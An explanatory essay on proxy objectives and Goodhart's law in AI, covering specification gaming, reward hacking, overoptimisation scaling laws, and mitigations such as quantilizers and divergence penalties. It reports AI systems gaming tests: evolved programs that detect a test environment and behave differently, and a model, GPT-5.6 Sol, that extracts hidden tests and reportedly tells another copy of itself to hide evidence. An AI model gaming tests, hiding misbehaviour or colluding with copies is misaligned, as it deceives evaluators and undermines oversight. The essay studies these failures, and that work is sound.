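Some people propose that an AI needs only one goal, such as freedom or democracy. Arbital calls their difficulty in accepting counterexamples the *apple pie problem*. If somebody says that a universe containing nothing but apple pie would be worth very little, a person who loves apple pie can mistake this for a claim that apple pie is bad. Agreeing that apple pie is the only goal an AI needs can sound like the highest possible praise. It is similarly easy to confuse "freedom is extremely valuable" with "an AI that maximised freedom and nothing else would be good", because people who believe the first claim have no wish to argue against the second.

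Arbital also compares the problem to office politics. An employee who wants a raise tells the boss that the raise will make the project more efficient. The employee has no reason to look for cheaper ways to do that, and will probably find fault with any that a colleague suggests. Similarly, a person who wants an AI to produce art and science may argue for compression progress and treat the encrypted stream as a rival proposal to defeat.

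People who had simply overlooked an option should change their minds soon after hearing about it. Arbital claims that people resist much more than this would predict, but its only evidence is personal experience, and it admits that people resist almost any argument. They may also have good reasons to resist. Looks showed that the objection to compression progress fails for an ideal compressor, so a defender could have questioned the objection for reasons other than attachment to the idea. Hibbard did revise the smile proposal.

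An experiment could test this. Half the participants would read about an AI that maximises freedom and half about one that maximises the number of postage stamps. Both groups would then hear about a plan that scores very high on the AI's objective and ruins everything else. If attachment is the cause, the people who read about freedom should be less willing to accept that the AI would choose the plan.

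A simpler explanation is that people don't take the word "maximise" literally. When a head teacher asks the staff to maximise attendance, they understand that they should raise it in the usual ways, as long as nothing more important suffers, and not lock the children in. Arbital suggests that many people imagine an AI in the same way, as if it wanted to produce some smiles as a hobby. They show that making people happy would produce *more* smiles, but don't ask whether something else would produce even more. This fits Arbital's impression that people who miss the alternative don't seem to have searched for one.

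People may fail to foresee the maximum because they consider only outcomes within limits they haven't stated. If so, their imagination and values are not at fault, and someone could correct the mistake by asking what would score even higher. The mistake is harmless among people, because they share those limits, but a computer program applies only the objective it is given.

### What happened to designers who ran their objectives

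*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs or virtual creatures on computers. These researchers score each candidate, keep the best, alter them at random and repeat many times.

Peter Krčah wanted creatures made of blocks to evolve the ability to jump. He scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced jumpers, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity started high up. Krčah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that each was a long thin pole with heavy blocks on top. It kicked the bottom of the pole off the ground and fell over head first,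 so the block that had started lowest swung high into the air without the creature jumping.

Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with harmful mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. He expected the copying speed to stay constant, and at first it did, but then it began to rise. The test environment always gave the programs the same inputs, and they had evolved to recognise these and stop copying during the test. When Ofria made the inputs random, the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so that some of them passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each line of programs copied itself in the main environment.

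Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of similar cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, since 2018. A well-known entry comes from Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who in 2016 described an OpenAI experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent trained to score points would learn to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon and circled there, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

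These cases help to separate the explanations. Nobody is deeply attached to jumping blocks, so the apple pie problem can't explain them. A filter against immoral options doesn't explain much either, because a tall tower isn't immoral. Most people would probably think of the tower if somebody asked them how to get a high centre of gravity, which suggests that nobody asked. But Krčah had already seen one loophole when he missed the next. Ofria was trying to stop his programs from getting faster, so he did treat them as something like opponents. But the flaw was in a detail of his own system, and he could easily have thought about the system for a long time without noticing it.

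The lists don't show how often objectives fail, because nobody submits an objective that worked as expected. Krakovna's list contained about 60 examples in 2020, which would be a failure rate of one half if researchers had tried 120 objectives by then, but one in a thousand if they had tried 60,000. The lists also leave out some failures, because researchers often treat a surprise as a bug to fix and never publish it, according to Lehman and colleagues. The lists do show that experienced people miss such options even in small simulated worlds, where the optimiser is much weaker than the one in Yudkowsky's argument.

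### Whether foresight can be trained or delegated

A more optimistic view is that finding bad maxima is a skill. A designer can learn to imagine extreme values for each thing the objective doesn't mention, or to treat the AI as an opponent trying to score as many points as possible. Knowledge of the subject reduced the error in the fault-tree studies, and Yudkowsky's quick reply to Schmidhuber suggests that practice helps.

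But that reply is only one success. To judge how well critics do, we would need to know how often they examined an objective, found nothing wrong and were mistaken. Critics also have an easier job than designers, because a critic needs to find only one bad option that scores higher than the good ones, while a designer who wants to be sure has to rule out every such option.

Having a machine do the search would overcome some of the limits of human imagination. In the dental surgery experiment, people were poor at generating suitable options but good at choosing among those they had. A machine could therefore generate high-scoring options, however abnormal or unpleasant, and people could judge them. Researchers already do this when they maximise an objective in a simulation and watch what happens. Krčah didn't foresee the falling pole, but he recognised the problem as soon as he saw it.

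Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search of this kind on the Starling reward model and found gibberish that scored very highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that a reward model overrates, then add those answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples. They report that this exposed weaknesses even in a large, state-of-the-art reward model, and that chatbots trained with the corrected reward models were less prone to reward hacking.

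The search still needs some way to recognise a bad answer, since the reward model under test gives it a high score. Bukharin and colleagues look for answers on which reward models disagree. This takes few resources and needs no formula for V, but it can't find a mistake that all the models share. If people judge instead, they have to understand what they see. A falling pole is easy to understand, but a long computer program or a plan for a national economy may not be.

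A search also finds only options it can reach. Krčah's creatures could fall over but couldn't rewrite the program that scored them, so no number of runs would have shown what they would do with that ability. Tests on a weak system can therefore mislead a designer in the same way as the smile maximiser's good early results.

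## Whether trained AI systems push their objectives that far

Modern AI training, like Krčah's program, can select only from what a system has already tried. It strengthens or weakens those behaviours, but it never lists every possible plan and picks the best. The encrypted stream and the molecular smileys might therefore be maxima that no trained system would ever look for.

### Reward as a way of forming habits

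Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning, makes the strongest case for this. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting good behaviour from a powerful AI. In that frame, the AI surveys all the outcomes it could bring about and chooses whichever one a rule ranks highest. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce an AI that chooses outcomes this way to maximise its reward.

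Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Turner questions whether it would, because its decisions come from the calculations the button has strengthened, and those are about rubbish. If the robot can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish, it has a reason not to.

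Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He thinks such agents are possible. If the robot already had the thought "this will earn a reward" just before it picked something up, the button would strengthen that thought too. He believes some people come to value reward in this way, and he expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in it, but he denies that it would normally be their main goal.

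Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, and some theorems support this description. One method, value iteration, keeps a table with an entry for every situation. It raises the entry for any situation that leads to a large reward, then the entries for situations that lead to that one, and so on back to the present. Turner points out that if people learned this way, they would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. The theorems rely on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a robot.

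The same reasoning applies to compression progress. Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at each step, and building an encryption device takes 50 particular steps in a row. An agent acting at random would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would almost certainly never earn the reward that could reinforce this behaviour. AIXI, the ideal agent that Schmidhuber uses as his standard, avoids this problem because it considers every plan in advance. Turner agrees that AIXI would pursue its reward regardless of the consequences, but as far as he knows, no real agent trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI during training. He concludes that developers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what kind of thinking their rewards strengthen.

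The argument is weaker for language models than for the robot, which learns about rubbish long before it learns about rewards. A language model has read a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, including descriptions of AI systems that seek rewards, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He also limited the essay to methods in which the training algorithm does not plan. A system trained this way might still learn to plan, and could then find the encryption device by thinking about it.

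### Selection for high scores, whatever the motive

Turner argues that training can select for high scores without producing systems that want them. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their goal. Selecting for one thing also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object in it, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

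This answers a question about motives well. But an agent that likes red objects and an agent that likes rewards will both run to the exit, and both will raise the score equally. A proxy can therefore shape a system's behaviour even if the system doesn't care about the proxy.

Researchers have variously predicted that powerful AI systems will seek reward, follow a collection of habits or pursue some almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a post published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that all these predictions share a justification, because each kind of system would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. The post uses "motivation" as a way of predicting what a system will do, and makes no claim about the mechanism inside it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is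 a natural guess, because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about means.

Differences in motive start to affect behaviour when circumstances change. If somebody moves the red object away from the exit, one agent follows it and the other doesn't. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after training. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives.

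In *best-of-n sampling*, the simplest kind of selection, a chatbot writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This process involves no motives, and the chatbot gets no reward and learns nothing from it. The user still tends to see answers that the reward model overrates, for the same reason that the analyst choosing among 30 options tends to be disappointed.

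### True value rises and then falls

People had often noticed that chatbots get worse when they are trained too hard to score well on a reward model, but measuring this properly would have required an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true value V. They also used it to judge pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these judgements. Each smaller model in turn served as the proxy U.

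They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. As the optimisation went on, U kept climbing, while V rose, reached a peak and fell. They measured how far the chatbot had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

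reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

Here V is zero for the original chatbot, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger α makes V rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. It follows from the formulas that under best-of-n, V returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, while under reinforcement learning the ratio is about 2.7.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. The table illustrates the formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

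| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

The fall is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Nobody has checked whether it holds for billions. If it did, V would keep falling without limit.

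Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, but β fell by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. The true value therefore peaked later and higher with larger reward models. More data also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

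Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters, and the true value peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy score and its true score was about the same. This is mild evidence against the worry that more capable systems exploit proxies more, but it comes from only two sizes, and both chatbots were far too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

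They blame the fall mainly on the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because V would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normally distributed. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the extra length stops helping.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the "true" value came from the gold model, which was itself trained on human judgements. People could dislike an answer that the gold model scores highly. The experiment measures how far a small model departs from the larger gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people. The small and large models were also built in the same way and may share mistakes, which would make the measured fall smaller than the real one.

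### Why the fall happens in small worlds

Nobody can calculate which chatbot would get the highest possible score from a reward model, but in a small simulated world a computer can calculate the best policy for a proxy exactly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 situations. In each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as V, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy from very low to nearly the maximum.

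V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. To explain why, Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. If we use these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

A robot that divides its day between cleaning and cooking gives a two-dimensional version. Let x be the fraction of the day it spends cleaning and y the fraction it spends cooking, so x + y can be at most 1. The owner values cooking more, but the proxy has the weights the wrong way round:

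V = x + 3y and U = 3x + y.

The robot starts out idle. The quickest way to raise U is to add three minutes of cleaning for every minute of cooking. This helps the owner too, and V reaches 1.5 when the day is full. After that, the robot can raise U only by replacing cooking with cleaning. By the time it cleans all day, U has risen from 2.5 to 3 and V has fallen from 1.5 to 1.

The outcome depends on the angle between the two directions. If the owner's values were V = 2x + y, which is closer to the proxy, V would keep rising after the day was full, from 1.75 to 2. In larger worlds the path runs into one face after another and changes direction each time, and V could start falling at any of these changes. The path also turns further from the proxy's direction as it goes, so the risk increases with optimisation pressure.

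The 19.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail. Designers don't make proxies by blending the truth with random numbers, and the figure includes every fall, however small. But it is relevant to the argument about global maxima. Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, the kind of algorithm that Turner says real systems don't resemble, and took it nearly to the proxy's maximum. In about four-fifths of the experiments, V never fell from its peak. So even a thorough maximiser can be fairly harmless when it has few options and its proxy is related to the true value.

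### Replications and an exception

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this doesn't avoid the problem. It used GPT-4's preferences between answers as a stand-in for V. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop V from falling, and may have made matters worse.

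Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original experiment with newer models and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They asked how the highest V that a chatbot reaches depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. For proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and four billion parameters, the peak followed

a + b√(ln M)

closely as M went from 600 to 300,000, where a and b are fitted constants. This is very slow growth. If the formula holds for larger M, a further improvement as big as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

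Aouad and colleagues also derive this slow growth from an idealised model, in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a chatbot that stays within a KL divergence of K can improve by at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second term is about 13.3, so the improvement can't exceed about 5.2 standard deviations however far the chatbot moves. Any optimisation beyond that point adds only risk. The limit comes from how much the comparisons reveal about V, as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

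These experiments strengthen the evidence for a peak but provide little evidence about what happens after it. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a chatbot had already written instead of training one, and they fitted the height of the peak but did not try to predict the size of the fall. The true value is again a model's score. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) fitted almost as well.

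An experiment in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) did not show the initial rise. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to answer yes-or-no questions about law. The proxy score depended on the number of citations, legal jargon terms and words in a response, and not on whether the answer was right. During training the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The share of test questions the model answered correctly fell from 50 to 7 per cent, mostly because it stopped giving answers. The share on which it reached a yes or no in the required format fell from 90 to 11 per cent.

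A limit on response length explains much of this. The model had to put its answer on the last line, but the program cut off every response at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Longer responses scored higher, so the responses grew until they hit the limit before reaching an answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A test with a higher limit would help settle this.

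The proxy had almost no connection with correct answers at the start, so there was no reason to expect V to rise first. Gao and colleagues' curve describes a proxy that people have made some effort to get right. The measure that Sahoo and Shenk call the true reward is also poor. It gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for none. On their test questions, the average works out at 0.10 before training and about 0.04 afterwards, so a model that had become nearly useless would have lost very little by this measure.

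### Cheating by frontier models

Most of these experiments used fairly small models and proxies built for research. The best evidence about the most capable systems comes from people who test them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to find its *time horizon* (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

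METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR doesn't give a figure for the model's cheating rate, but reports that it was higher than for any public model it had previously evaluated with the same set-up.

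The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model's work on the same tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of what the model can do. An employer who looked only at the scores would think it could handle nearly seven weeks' full-time work, when the figure may be closer to a day and a half.

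METR's test was not part of the model's training, so cheating on it earned no reward. The cheating fits Turner's account, in which training leaves habits that persist without a reward. But it also fits a model that seeks high scores wherever it sees a test, and METR did observe the model reasoning about how the evaluation worked. METR doesn't establish what caused the cheating, and notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Training that rewards code for passing automatic tests is a likely cause, since a cheat that passes gets the same reward as a genuine solution.

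METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer signs of cheating, since that model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, their proxy becomes the absence of *detected* cheating, and a model can score well on it either by not cheating or by hiding its cheating. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

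### How near these systems come to a maximum

Exploiting a proxy is much easier than maximising it. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers takes about 16 bits of selection, because 2¹⁶ is roughly 65,000. Picking one string from the 10²⁰⁰⁰ or more that a reward model could score takes over 6,600 bits. Reinforcement learning can optimise further than best-of-n sampling, but it still starts from behaviour the model already has some chance of producing.

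Training can stop well below a proxy's maximum, as it did with Sahoo and Shenk's. They capped each of the proxy's three parts, so the highest possible score was 6. A person who knew the formula could probably have got close to 6 by filling a paragraph with case names and Latin, although the length limit put the maximum itself out of reach. After 476 training steps, the model scored only about 1.7. More training might have raised the score, but training to 1.7 had already made the model nearly useless.

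GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is different, because most tests of code have a maximum score that a model can reach. A program that exploits a bug in the tests can get that score, but so can an honest program that passes every hidden test. Yudkowsky's argument is about objectives on which something worthless scores far *higher* than anything good, as molecular smileys do when the objective is the number of smiles. None of these experiments shows a trained system reaching a maximum like that.

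A system can still do harm long before it gets near a maximum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, V began to fall after a modest amount of optimisation. The estimate of one chance in 10⁵⁰ for the encryption device assumed that the agent acts at random, but a model that can write software already knows how ciphers work. If its training ever led it to look for data that a short key would explain, it could put the 50 steps together deliberately, even if it had never been rewarded for them.

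## Whether optimisation can be limited or the objective kept open

Designers can limit how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective, or leave the objective open to correction while the system runs. Both approaches give up some of what a maximiser could achieve, and their guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to check.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 as an alternative to a maximiser. It needs a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as what a competent person might do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy U and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might take.

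Suppose q is 0.01. The top actions had 1 per cent of the probability between them and now have all of it, so each becomes 100 times as likely. No action can gain more than that. If D(a) is the probability of an action under the trusted distribution, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

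The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what the trusted distribution would cause, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains in its summary of Taylor's results. This limit holds even if every harmful action is in the top 1 per cent. The designer needs to be confident that people rarely cause harm, but doesn't need a formula for it. If one person in a billion would build the encryption device, the quantilizer builds it with a probability of at most one in ten million, whereas a maximiser would certainly build it.

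A common objection to systems that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximiser to do the job for them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the decision to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That distribution depends on what people normally do, so the protection weakens as people delegate tasks to powerful AI systems more often.

A quantilizer can't do much better than the people it copies. Choosing the best of 100 random attempts has the same limit, because it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely either. If only one researcher in a billion would think of a plan to cure a disease, the quantilizer will almost certainly miss it.

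The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. A system that quantilizes three decisions separately, with q = 0.01 each time, can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

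### How useful the guarantee is

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true value V into the proxy U and a hidden part that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, and in people's own behaviour it costs k points on average. A quantilizer is then certain to achieve, on average, at least

(average U of the top fraction) − k/q.

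If k is 1 and q is 0.01, the hidden loss from quantilizing could be as high as 100 points, compared with 1 point for imitating people. Quantilizing therefore has the better guarantee only if the top 1 per cent of actions score over 99 points more than average on the proxy. If the gain is smaller, imitation is safer.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can be a large benefit. Suppose 99 of a person's 100 usual actions each do 10,000 points of hidden harm, and the other does 990,000 points of hidden good. The average is zero, so the person's behaviour looks harmless. But if the beneficial action has a low proxy score, the quantilizer never chooses it and does 10,000 points of harm every time. With larger numbers, the loss could be any size.

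If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that this is the right assumption for a fully autonomous AI, because its actions could have complicated effects far into the future. The post leaves open whether any important task meets Taylor's conditions.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. The proxies were deliberately poor. One rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on it fell over. Another was the score in a pinball game, which an agent could raise by keeping the ball bouncing between two bumpers.

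The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on true performance in all three games. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer controlling the robot also did much better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. This is consistent with the theory, which limits the harm but doesn't promise an improvement.

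### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers already limit optimisation when they train chatbots, either by adding a KL penalty or by stopping training before the true value starts to fall. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limiting how much information the agent acquires about its environment.

Early stopping would work well for the curves that rise to a peak and then fall, if the designer knew where the peak was. Gao and colleagues could find it because they used a larger model as a stand-in for the true value. A developer without one can ask people to judge samples during training, but this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones.

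Neth suggests a general version of early stopping that he calls "chill optimization". The designer builds the best available proxy, optimises it until things start getting worse, then stops and looks for a better one. The designer only needs to know whether V is going up or down. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, starting from (3, 3), the designer would stop soon after V reached 6.58, instead of letting it fall to 4.25.

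Neth considers this plausible for public policy and for AI, but he doesn't test it, and he notes several difficulties. V may fall from the start. The damage may be delayed, so the designer notices it too late. A natural disaster may lower V while the optimisation is helping, leading the designer to stop for the wrong reason. An AI system might also resist being switched off, though he thinks this last problem is arguably easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every situation.

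A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. A KL penalty applies to the KL divergence, which is an average of logarithms, so a rare action can become enormously more likely while barely increasing the penalty. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, some answers became 10¹⁴ times as likely with a divergence of about 0.003 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a much larger divergence, 4.6 nats, but could have made those answers at most 100 times as likely.

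### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) look for a penalty with a stronger guarantee. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across situations and actions. They define reward hacking as doing worse than this base policy.

One example is a road network where a few self-driving cars help to control the traffic. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. But a system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway entrances, so that cars already on the motorway moved freely and the rest waited indefinitely.

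Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from the base policy by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the average, over what the new policy does, of

(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the base policy) − 1.

If ΔV and ΔU are the changes in true and proxy reward, and σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy, then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

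Take a chatbot answering a single question, with normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the new chatbot gives only answers from the top quarter, as a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would. Each becomes four times as likely, so χ² is 3, and the average proxy score rises by 1.27 standard deviations. The true reward must then rise by at least

(1.27 − 0.6 × 1.73) / 0.8 ≈ 0.29 standard deviations.

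If the chatbot gives only answers from the top 1 per cent, χ² is 99 and the bound drops to about −4.1, so the true reward could fall. The correlation would have to be above about 0.96 to guarantee any improvement with such strict selection. The bound is cautious because it assumes very little about the errors. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true reward would rise by about 2.1 standard deviations.

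The χ² divergence depends on the ratio of the probabilities rather than its logarithm, so it is much more sensitive to rare, extreme answers. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is about 0.003 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 10¹⁰.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations a policy leads to, as well as the actions it takes. They trained a system to give insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, using a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the system's actions, but over many steps it moves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on situations would detect this. For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, penalties based on situations and on actions are equivalent.

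They tested the penalties in four simulated environments and on a chatbot, training each system five times. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better). The χ² column gives results for the penalty on situations and actions together, except for the chatbot.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
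| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes (toy grid) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty gave worse results than the base policy on every task. With the χ² penalty, results were better than the base policy on all five. The improvement was about 86 per cent of that from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only about 11 per cent in the pandemic task. In the chatbot task, the χ² penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The chatbot's "true" reward also came from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough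 optimisation could exploit that model too.

These figures use whichever penalty strength worked best. A designer who can't measure V would struggle to choose it, and the theoretically recommended strength depends on r, which also involves V. The χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess may be enough. The bound also applies only to policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does, so the method discourages unusual actions whether they would lead to a great discovery or block a motorway.

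### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting how hard an agent optimises can make even a very uninformative proxy useful. By their Theorem 1, a proxy must contain a great deal of information about V before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Theorem 3, *Goldilocks' law*, concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a random choice among the policies that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or V. However few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy.

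Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors. Choosing at random yields 0.5 on average. A tip that is right 55 per cent of the time contains only about 0.007 bits of information, but an agent that favours the suggested door does slightly better than 0.5. The theorem requires that some of the equally promising policies turn out better than others; if both doors hid the same prize, the tip would be worthless.

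This shows that optimisation can be useful well below the maximum. It doesn't show that the proxy people write will be one of the good ones, or how to find the right level of pressure. The improvement may also be tiny, and Marklund and colleagues offer no experiments on it. They stress that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce, and regard reducing the risk without losing that value as an important open problem.

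### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A system could also treat U as evidence about V. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her objective doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

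Their robot instead asks which true objectives could have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that she chose an objective that works well in the environment she was designing for. In symbols,

P(U | V) ∝ exp(β × average V from pursuing U in the training environment),

where β represents how good Alice is at designing objectives. The robot combines this with its prior beliefs about V. Her preference for dirt is informative, because ignoring it would have led to worse routes in training. Her silence about lava is not, because there was no lava in training and any attitude to it would have produced the same behaviour.

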